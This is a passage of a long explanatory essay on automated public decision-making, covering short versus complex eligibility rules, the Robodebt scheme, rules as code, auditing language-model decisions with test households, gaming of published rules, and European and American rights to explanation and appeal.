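Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a more complex rule can always beat a simple rule of this kind on both counts. For example, admitting the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays beats drawing lots. They also prove that simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. A college that reads every essay learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but once it stops reading them, it can use group membership to guess at the missing information. Doing so raises the graduation rate from 68 to 74 per cent but leaves every disadvantaged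 applicant worse off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

The theorem does not imply that the most complex rule is the fairest. In the example, reading every essay produces the most graduates but leaves disadvantaged applicants with 14 fewer places than drawing lots does. The rule that improves both outcomes treats the two groups differently, which may be unlawful. That rule is only one sentence longer than the lottery, so an agency could often add a well-chosen exception, like the one for people who have just left hospital, to recover some of what it lost by simplifying.

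The proof also does not cover every short rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to linear scores, which add up weighted facts. Jung's bail table ignores most facts, as their simple rules do, but it adds up points, so the proof may not apply to it.

Evidence from real programmes is more reassuring than the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues compared how accurately simple models, complex models and current practice ranked Danish students of different sexes, origins and social backgrounds. The gaps between groups were broadly similar for all three, though one complex network did somewhat better. By other measures of fairness, the models' error rates differed between groups, generally to the disadvantage of those that had historically fared worse. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) covers programmes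 in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and reports that disparities could be reduced with almost no loss of accuracy. This suggests that an agency could correct an unfair short rule with little loss of accuracy, although the study did not test simplicity directly.

But the correction may make the rule harder to follow. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that methods for improving fairness often transform the data in ways that people cannot interpret, and that searching for the best rule that is both simple and fair can take a lot of computing. It is easier for a ministry to start by listing the people who do worse under the short rule than under the model and looking for what they have in common. If most are carers, for example, it can add a line about carers.

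### When no short rule will do

Some decisions depend on information that no list of facts captures. For example, a points table cannot be used to read a number plate from a photograph. Jung and colleagues excluded image recognition by limiting their 22 datasets to problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the facts given. But the law can still be short if the model only establishes a fact and a general rule sets the consequence. Speed cameras already work this way, and drivers do not need to understand the software that reads their plates because they can check the reading against the photograph. This is much less satisfactory when the model's finding is something like "likely to commit fraud", which nobody can check by looking.

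Other decisions depend on combinations of many facts. If each combination of 20 facts needs its own answer, any short rule will get many cases wrong. The right policy may also change faster than people can learn it, as it does when ice forms on a bridge. Or a short rule may perform nearly as well on average as the learned policy but make a few errors that are too serious to accept, as when a hospital decides who needs emergency surgery. The agency should check for these problems by trying several forms of rule and measuring how much worse each performs, since the bail judges might also have assumed that two facts could never be enough.

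If every short rule performs too much worse than the model, an agency that hands out money can guarantee what the short rule would pay and use the model only to increase that amount. Claimants would then have a known minimum to plan around and could not lose money because of a calculation nobody can explain. This works less well for emergency flats, because giving one family a flat because the model ranks it higher takes the flat from a family the short rule would have put first.

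## Publishing the rules and checking that the system applies them

A short rule or a guaranteed payment helps people only if they can find out what it is and the software applies it. Fuller used the term "congruence" for agreement between the published rules and the enforced ones. An automated system can lack congruence without anyone intending to deceive, because someone has to translate the published rules into code, and even a plain rule leaves that person a lot to decide.

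### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much programmers have to decide for themselves when they automate the enforcement of a speed limit. They gave 52 programmers speed data from a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, along with a file of speed limits. Each programmer worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

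Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and a second had to implement its intent, a contrast that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) also reports. The third group heard a spoken briefing and worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

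Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports results ranging from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Under the strictest approach, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where police stationed at most two cars a day.

The students all had the same numbers for the car's speed and the limit, but they differed over what counts as one offence and how much speeding to tolerate. Suppose a car records its speed every second on a road with a limit of 55 mph. The driver does 58 for four minutes, slows to 54 for a few seconds behind a lorry, and then does 62 for one minute.

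| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 300 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

A driver who knows only the number on the sign cannot tell which of these rules applies. Some tolerance also has a practical purpose, since hills in the experiment pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. The researchers thought that programs would keep varying widely unless a legislature or police force took precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. Such a specification determines who gets a ticket, so drivers should be able to read it too.

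### The strike zone in the rulebook and in the software

Baseball has a well-documented example of numbers that exist only in the software. When a batter does not swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The rulebook sets the bottom of the box just below the batter's kneecap and the top halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured when the batter is ready to swing.

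In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied the camera system that Major League Baseball now uses to settle teams' appeals against umpires' calls. The system enforces a different strike zone, a flat plane above the middle of the plate. The top is at 53.5 per cent of the batter's standing height and the bottom at 27 per cent, so for a six-foot batter the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

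The league had a reason for each departure from the rulebook. The cameras could not measure a batter's stance reliably enough. Because fans wanted more action, officials tried several percentages and watched how they affected strikeouts and walks. A three-dimensional box turned some steep curveballs into strikes. That is correct under the rulebook, but umpires usually call those pitches balls, and players found the change uncomfortable.

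The strike zone also changed during the seven years of trials. Its top dropped from 56 per cent of the batter's height in 2021 to 51 per cent in 2022, which is 3.6 inches for the six-foot batter and more than the width of the ball. A pitcher who had learned the 2021 zone and had not heard about the change would have made systematic mistakes. People therefore need to know which version of a rule is in force and when it took effect.

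Wang and colleagues argue that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This describes a player's situation well, since the 53.5 per cent decides the call. It would be a dangerous principle for law, because nobody could complain that the software had got the rule wrong. When a government finds that its program does not match the statute, it should correct the program or ask the legislature to change the statute.

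People may also trust a system without knowing that the rules it applies differ from the published ones. The league shows a ten-second animation of each disputed pitch, and one fan said the system was 99 per cent accurate, although the league has published no performance figures. The animation shows where the ball went relative to the software's zone, so viewers cannot tell from it that the rulebook describes a different zone.

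### What people need to see

A housing ministry that publishes a benefit rule should include everything that could change a household's result:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule in plain words | A household qualifies if its income is below $30,000 |
| The version and its start date | Version 7, for claims made from 1 April |
| Thresholds and formulas that the software adds | Income is the total for the 12 months before the claim, rounded down to a whole dollar |
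| The order of the steps | The program deducts childcare costs before it compares income with the limit |
| Where the facts come from | Wages come from employers' payroll reports, by date of payment |
| Worked cases | One household at $29,999, one at exactly $30,000 and one with a lodger |

The ministry also has to keep old versions available, because someone disputing a decision from last March needs the rules that applied last March.

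Publishing the source code does not replace any of this. Few claimants can read code, and the figure that matters to them may be in a separate settings file or database. Even lawyers miss mistakes in code that closely follows the structure of a statute. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language designed for legislation and a study in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then read some American tax law in that language. Seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of them missed a bug the researchers had planted. The paper calls the results very encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers did not know American tax law.

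*When logic lays down the law* (2018) rightly points out that many people cannot understand technical legal prose either. That is a reason to add plain-language explanations and worked cases to both the legal text and the formal rules.

The weights of a trained model are even less useful to the public, because they are a long list of numbers and usually no single number corresponds to a condition such as "income below $30,000". Koster and colleagues had full access to their flower-sharing allocator and still had to feed it false figures to find out what it was doing. Code and weights are still worth releasing because experts can run them on cases of their own.

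### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that was not in the statute to recover welfare debts. The government started the scheme in 2015 as a budget measure to reclaim supposed overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on the income for that fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that this "income averaging", as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

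To see how averaging creates a debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student has no work for half the year and correctly claims $500 for each of 13 fortnights. She then gets a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

Averaging turns this into $1,000 for every fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be

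500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75.

The program therefore calculates that the student was overpaid 13 times, by $425 each time, and bills her for $5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, so the method worked worst for people with casual, seasonal or part-year work, who are also likely to need benefits.

According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services in January and February 2015, before the scheme began, that the plan might need a change in the law. On 20 February the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility. Cabinet ministers later approved the scheme based on a proposal that did not disclose that the government would use averaging to decide what people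 were entitled to. The commission found the proposal misleading.

According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. A later government counted more than 500,000 victims and, in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accused its predecessors of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. Robodebt ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

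The software did what its designers wanted, so a tester could have found the error only by comparing its output with the statute. A single case with uneven income would have been enough. If the agency had published the sentence "We divide your yearly income by 26", any welfare lawyer could have spotted the error on the first day. Officials who knew about the legal problem went ahead anyway, so publication might not have stopped the scheme that soon. It works best when someone outside the agency has the power to act on what it reveals.

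The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how automated decisions work, and that they make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a way of publishing tribunal rulings that settle significant points of social security law. Those rulings are part of the rules because they determine what the wording means.

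### Writing the rule as code

Some governments want to avoid a separate translation step by drafting legislation in a form that computers can execute. This approach, known as rules as code, can mean writing the code and the ordinary text together, so that problems in one lead to changes in the other.

Take the rule "A household qualifies if its income is below $30,000 and it has lived in the city for a year." One translation is:

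```
IF   income of all adults, 12 months before claim  <  30,000
AND  months the claimant has lived in the city     >=  12
THEN the household qualifies
ELSE the household does not qualify
```

The programmer has made several decisions that the sentence left open. A teenager's wages do not count. The relevant year is the one ending on the day of the claim, not the last tax year. Only the claimant must have lived in the city for 12 months, so a partner could have arrived last week. If legislators have the code when they vote, they can accept or change these decisions. Otherwise, someone in the housing ministry makes them later, and a private company that builds a benefits calculator may make them differently. A computer can also check the conditions for contradictions and gaps, and estimate how many households would gain or lose.

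Running a law as code can expose an ambiguity that careful reading misses. Coppola (*One Vote, Several Parliaments*, 2026) programmed Italy's electoral law and ran it on the votes from the 2022 general election. Officials work out how many seats each coalition or party has won nationally, then distribute those seats among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, leftover seats go to the coalitions or parties with the largest remainders, excluding any that have already reached their national total. The law does not specify how to coordinate these steps between constituencies.

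That omission can change who gets elected. Suppose North and South each have one leftover seat. Party X has the largest remainder in both but is owed only one more seat nationally, and party Y comes second in both. If officials start with North, X gets the seat there and Y gets the one in South. If they start with South, the two parties swap seats. Each party has the same number of deputies either way, but different people enter parliament.

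Although no individual sentence of the law is obscure, the computer scientist Silvia Crafa had already identified three possible readings of the text, and Coppola measured the difference between them. The reading that officials apply gives the same result whatever the order of the constituencies, unless there are ties. A second reading takes the constituencies one at a time. In the order of the official worksheets, it replaces four deputies with four others. Across 1,000 random orders, it produced 560 different outcomes, and 29 per cent of the orders left one or two seats that no rule in the text could fill.

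Legislators could look for such problems before they vote by having two teams separately turn a draft law into code and run both programs on the same cases. Wherever the answers differed, the legislature would have a question to settle. The 52 speeding programs suggest that there would be quite a few of these questions.

### What code should leave open

The main objection to rules as code is that some of these questions should stay open until a real case arises. Diver expands this defence of open legal language, which Hildebrandt shares, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. Legislators know they cannot fix in advance how people will understand a rule as society changes, and self-enforcing code changes someone's situation before anyone has interpreted the rule.

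*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) adds that code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which gives developers the power to build in their own interpretation. *When logic lays down the law* also warns that if an algorithm were the law, people could challenge only the law itself and could no longer argue that an official had applied it wrongly.

Suppose a woman has lived in the city for 20 years but spent the last five months in another town, nursing her dying father. A judge could easily find that she "has lived in the city for a year". The program could count only seven of the last twelve months and refuse her claim. If the legislature had enacted only the code, the refusal would be correct.

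The objection is strong against laws that exist only as code and enforce themselves. Diver places these at one end of a spectrum and ordinary legislation tagged for easier searching near the other, and thinks that some versions of rules as code could improve legal protection. Where code accompanies a text that prevails in any conflict, a judge can still help the woman. Officials have always had to settle open questions to process claims, often in manuals that few people read, and published code at least lets the public see their answers. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) takes the middle position that some, but not all, legal rules should become more formal.

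A ministry can reduce the problem further by having the program decide only clear cases and send the rest to a caseworker. Here, the program could send on every claimant who has been away for more than a month. If 3 per cent of 200,000 claimants have, caseworkers would have to read 6,000 files instead of all 200,000. People may still treat the program's answer as legally accurate when it is not, a risk Diver identifies with benefits calculators, and caseworkers may do the same.

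*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software would check the law each time an AI agent acts. An independent registry would link every agent to a person or company that answers for it. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal documents for the software to evaluate. A "legal context clause" would bring in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force when the agent acts.

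AULA is meant to make AI agents accountable, and its "legal legibility" means that the legal system can recognise and regulate what agents do. This is closer to Scott's sense of legibility than to the sense in which people can read the rules. One of AULA's features would still be useful to people claiming benefits. If every benefit decision recorded the version of the law in force when the program made it, a claimant could check that the program had used the right one.

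Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of harm from automation without adequate legal control. Whether AULA would have prevented that harm depends on who wrote the machine-readable rule. AULA would have blocked the debts if the rule followed the statute's fortnightly calculation, but would have approved every one if the rule used the department's averaging formula. Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the proposal's limits and leave empirical validation as an open question.

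### When a language model applies the rule

A language model that reads a rule and a claim and then decides may give different answers to the same facts, unlike ordinary code. Kolt cites research that reaches different conclusions about such models. *Judge AI* (2025) and *Silicon Formalism* (2026), both by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, assess language models as judges, while a December 2025 paper by Jonathan Choi is titled *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. A ministry cannot determine from these papers whether its own system is reliable, because its model, instructions and rules will differ from those the researchers tested, and its supplier will probably replace the model within months.

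An agency can measure consistency directly. If a model approves a claim with probability p each time it runs, the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p). For a claim that the model approves nine times in ten, two neighbours with identical circumstances would have an 18 per cent chance of getting different decisions.

Engineers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose its most probable answer. That does not help two neighbours who describe the same circumstances differently. One writes "We have a lodger" and the other "My mother's friend rents our spare room", and the model may count the rent as income for only one of them.

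Even perfect consistency would not be enough, because a system can apply a faulty formula to everyone, as Robodebt did. It is safer for the model to establish only the facts, as speed cameras do. For example, the model records "one lodger, $400 a month", the claimant confirms or corrects this, and ordinary code applies the income rule.

### An audit with known answers

The ministry can find many failures by running the system on a fixed set of imaginary households. Lawyers should work out the correct result for each household from the statute, without looking at the program. If they took the results from the program's specification, a scheme like Robodebt would pass the test.

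| Test household | Right answer | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Income of exactly $30,000 | Does not qualify | Someone coded "below" as "at or below" |
| $28,000 in the 12 months before the claim, $35,000 in the last tax year | Qualifies | The program uses the wrong year |
| An earlier household with a new surname | Same as before | The model reacts to names |
| An earlier household with the facts in another order | Same as before | The model depends on presentation |
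| An earlier household, with "lodger" replaced by a description | Same as before | The model depends on one word |

The last three rows matter most for language models. A tester can produce thousands of such variations with little effort, and can see that two versions of one household got different decisions without knowing the right answer.

Passing a small test does not prove much. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives e ≈ 3/n, so after 300 cases without an error, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A system that makes a million decisions could still get almost 10,000 of them wrong.

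A random sample can also miss rules that rarely apply. If one claimant in 500 has just left hospital, there is a 55 per cent chance that a random sample of 300 includes nobody covered by the hospital exception. The ministry therefore needs to write test cases for every exception and for both sides of every threshold. It also needs to draw a random sample of real claims, because only real claims can reveal that an employer's payroll report was wrong.

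The ministry should repeat the whole test after every update to the model, its instructions, the code or the data sources, and compare the old and new answers for each household. If the old model got 30 of 1,000 households wrong and the new one gets 30 different households wrong, accuracy is still 97 per cent, but the update has changed 60 decisions. For those households, the rules have changed without anyone enacting a change. The ministry should hold back the update until someone has explained each changed decision. It should also keep some of the test households secret, or the supplier could tune the system to pass.

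Outsiders can sometimes audit a system more strictly by building their own version of it. Coppola's program, using officials' reading of the law, matched the official winners by name in 389 of 391 seats. The other two were among four seats that a parliamentary committee was already investigating. Comparing names was strict enough to expose errors in the program caused by misreading a single sentence of the law. It also helped to reveal that officials calculate one quotient from only the lists that qualified for seats, although the law refers to all the lists.

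Coppola could do this because Italy publishes its election data. A ministry cannot publish its claimants' bank statements, but it could let anyone submit imaginary households to the live program and see the decisions.

### Will people game the rules?

Officials often want to keep thresholds secret because people will exploit them. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the standard model, an agency announces a rule, and people then alter the facts the rule relies on whenever the gain outweighs the effort or expense.

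Suppose a city licenses couriers who have logged at least 100 hours of training. The licence is worth $600 to a courier, and faking an hour in the log costs $20 in trouble and risk. In general, if passing is worth b and each faked unit costs c, people will fake up to b/c units. Here that is 30 hours, so couriers with as few as 70 hours of real training can get a licence.

The city could raise the requirement to 130 hours. Couriers would then need at least 100 real hours to make cheating worthwhile, which is what the city originally wanted. But an honest courier with 110 hours would fail, while one with the same training who fakes 20 more would pass. A better response is to make faking harder. If the city checks logs against the training centres' records and this raises the cost of faking to $200 an hour, couriers can profitably fake only three hours. The city could also replace the log with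 a driving test.

A courier who responds to the rule by doing 30 more hours of training is complying with it, but a program that checks only the log cannot distinguish that courier from one who fakes the hours. An agency can distinguish the two responses by asking whether it would be happy if everyone did the same thing. The streets would probably be safer if every courier trained for longer, but the requirement would be worthless if they all faked the log.

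Speed cameras produce both kinds of response. *Data Enforced* (2021) examined 29 camera sites in Washington, D.C., and found that the share of passing traffic that received a ticket fell from 1.18 per cent in the first month to 0.79 per cent after a year. This fall is consistent with drivers starting to obey the limit, but also with drivers learning to brake for the camera and speed up again. An average-speed system makes the second tactic much less useful because it measures speed over a whole stretch of road. Its designers can safely publish the formula, since the easiest way to avoid a ticket is to drive more slowly.

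The baseball league's choice of standing height has a similar advantage, because a batter who crouches shrinks the rulebook's strike zone but not the software's. The league chose standing height because of unreliable data, not to prevent gaming, but other designers could look for facts that are hard to fake and closely tied to the rule's purpose.

Publishing a tolerance is harder for officials to accept, because many drivers will treat the top of the tolerance as the real limit. Those drivers are not cheating, but if the higher speed is too fast for the road, the authority should reduce the tolerance to the minimum needed to allow for hills and measurement errors.

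Secrecy also tends to favour experienced cheats over honest people. The earlier estimate from learning theory was that about 140 examples are enough to work out a list of conditions on ten yes-or-no facts. A fraud ring can submit that many claims and compare the results, while an honest claimant whose only claim is rejected may never find out what they should have done differently.

An agency can instead publish the rule but keep secret which claims it will check. Suppose a false claim pays $500, and anyone caught has to repay it and pay a $4,500 penalty. Cheating loses money on average if the chance of a check is more than 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10 per cent. The agency can announce that it checks slightly more than one claim in ten, chosen at random. Knowing this doesn't help fraudsters as long as they can't predict which claims will be chosen.

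## Giving people a way to challenge decisions and rules

Audits and random checks will miss some mistakes, and the person who loses money is often the first to notice one. That person may say that the agency has the facts wrong, that it has misapplied the rule, or that the rule itself should change. Each challenge requires different information, and an agency that handles one well may make another impossible.

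### One refused claim, challenged three times

Suppose Ana applies for housing benefit. Under the published rule, a household qualifies if its adults had a combined income below $30,000 over the last 12 months. The program calculates $33,200 and refuses. If the ministry told her only the total, she could do little more than say that it seemed high. But her letter lists each item:

| Item | In the program's decision | With the facts corrected | With the rule also applied correctly |
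|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's wages | $27,900 | $27,900 | $27,900 |
| Rent from a lodger | $4,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Her 16-year-old son's wages | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Total | $33,200 | $30,800 | $30,300 |

The program multiplied the lodger's rent of $400 a month by 12, although he moved out after six months. To correct this, Ana needs a bank statement and has to know what figure the program used and where it came from, but she does not have to understand the rule.

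Counting the wages of Ana's son is a different kind of mistake. Everyone agrees that he earned $500, but the rule counts only adults' wages. Ana can spot the mistake if she has the wording of the rule that applied on the day she claimed and can see that the program included his wages. A caseworker can correct her total in a minute, but the same fault probably affects every household with a working teenager, so the ministry should also repair the program and reopen the other cases.

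Ana has now won two arguments and still gets nothing, because she is $300 over the limit. The only thing left for her to challenge is the rule itself. She might say that it is harsh to withhold a whole benefit over $300, or that a lodger's rent should count only after heating and repairs. Her own file will be of little use, because she needs to know why the ministry chose a sharp cut-off, how many households fall just above it, and what a gradual reduction would cost. A caseworker cannot change the limit, and a judge usually cannot either unless the limit breaks a higher law. She has to persuade the ministry or the legislature, and a change would normally help only with later claims. Chiao's claim that contestation suffices for the rule of law is therefore easier to accept for disputes about facts and their treatment than for disputes about the rule.

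### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, Ana might first turn to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the organisation must let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, as one probably would for a public benefit, the GDPR requires only that this law contain suitable safeguards, so what Ana can demand would depend on her country.

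Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, calculating a fraud score could count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it, although a claimant may struggle to prove that they do.

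In a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the Court set out how much an organisation must explain. An Austrian phone company turned down a customer, known in court as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment published by BAILII, the information CK later received showed that she had very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

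A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list was strict:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

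In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access, according to a passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because most customers could not follow it. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a firm that wants to protect a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

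Telling people what would have changed the result helps them plan, but it may not help them find a mistake. Ana could learn that she would have qualified with $3,201 less income and still not discover that the program had counted six months of rent from an absent lodger. The expert's list would have shown her that. A good explanation would begin with the short version and add the breakdown for anyone who wants to check it.

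Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the current text still applies in early December. The Council also wants to simplify how organisations deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, which could make it easier to dismiss someone like CK.

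### Has Article 86 of the AI Act started?

The GDPR may not help someone whose case an official actually considered, even if the official relied on AI. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

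The article does not give people a right to have the decision changed. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, argues that an explanation should therefore tell people enough to decide whether to complain. If it revealed, for example, that nobody had supervised the system properly, the person could complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked.

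In a guide for consumers, the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. About a week before that date, the EU published amendments to the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new schedule, which keeps the general start date and does not move Article 86. But the amending regulation on EUR-Lex delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the kinds of system Article 86 covers as high-risk.

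A ministry could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. A claimant could reply that the article refers to a list that has been in the Act since 2024. The claimant's reading at least gives the article some effect in the meantime, but the ministry's fits the text about as well, and a court may have to decide between them.

Some people could wait much longer. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into use before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if the design later changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A housing ministry that installs a model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change it might therefore owe Ana no explanation under the Act for almost three years. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people,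 so it would probably not have covered Robodebt.

### Posts and parcels

Online platforms must follow a more detailed procedure under the Digital Services Act (DSA). They must publish their terms in plain and unambiguous language and explain how they use algorithms and human reviewers to moderate content. The largest platforms must also publish a short summary of their terms. A platform that removes a post must tell the user which rule it applied, on what facts, whether it used automation and how to appeal. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, free or for a small fee, but the platform does not have to follow its decision.

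Couriers and drivers have rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. What a courier can do this month depends on whether their country met the deadline. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and the main factors those systems use. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. A courier can ask for an explanation and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.

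The directive also requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about major changes to automated systems. Consultation gives couriers some influence over what the rules will be, while most of the other European rights help people dispute the facts or how a platform applied a rule.

### Due process in the United States

In the United States, the Constitution bars the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Protection is less settled for first-time applicants like Ana. Due process does not bind private companies, so an American in CK's position would have to rely on consumer credit laws.

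The law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was eroding these protections. Her main example was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Claimants could not find out which rules the program had used against them, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that agencies train hearing officers to recognise their bias towards computer output, and require them to explain in detail how far they had relied on that output.

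In deciding how much procedure someone is due, American courts weigh what the person could lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden on the government. This test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A rough version is that a safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to examine the housing program, and Ana's benefit is worth $6,000 a year. No court would order the examination for her sake alone. But if the expert had a one in five chance of finding a fault that wrongly excludes 2,000 households, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 2,000 × $6,000, or $2.4 million a year. Citron made essentially this argument, that an expensive hearing for one person can be worth the money because the same program decides a great many cases.

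Due process rarely helps people who object to a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court decided that when a rule affects very many people, they have no constitutional right to an individual hearing before the government adopts it. Americans can instead comment on a proposed federal regulation, petition an agency to change an existing one, or ask a court to strike it down for exceeding the statute. Citron objected that programmers can change policy in code without giving anyone the chance to comment.

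### How many people challenge, and how many win

These rights do little good if hardly anyone uses them. Crawford cites a report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions makes about 12 million social security decisions a year. In the year to March 2023, people lodged 2,490 applications for judicial review in England and Wales, on all subjects. Even if every application had been about benefits, that would have been about one for every 4,800 decisions.

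The comparison makes challenges look rarer than they are. Many of those 12 million decisions gave claimants what they wanted, and someone who disagrees with a benefit decision normally asks the department to reconsider and then appeals to a tribunal. Crawford acknowledges that such bodies handle far more cases than the courts and are easier to use. But her point about the courts is hard to dispute. She quotes the scholar Bruce Dyer, who observed that judicial review is usually practical only for companies and wealthy people with a lot at stake, partly because the loser may have to pay the other side's costs.

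People who do appeal often win. In recent years, claimants have won roughly two-thirds of UK tribunal hearings on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. According to the European Commission, independent dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The number of disputes is tiny compared with the millions of posts these platforms remove.

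People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these percentages do not mean that most of the original decisions were wrong. Suppose the housing ministry refuses 100,000 claims, 10,000 of them wrongly. A quarter of the wrongly refused households appeal, compared with 2 per cent of the others, and the reviewers always decide correctly.

| Refused households | Number | Appeal | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
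| Wrongly refused | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Correctly refused | 90,000 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,300 | 2,500 |

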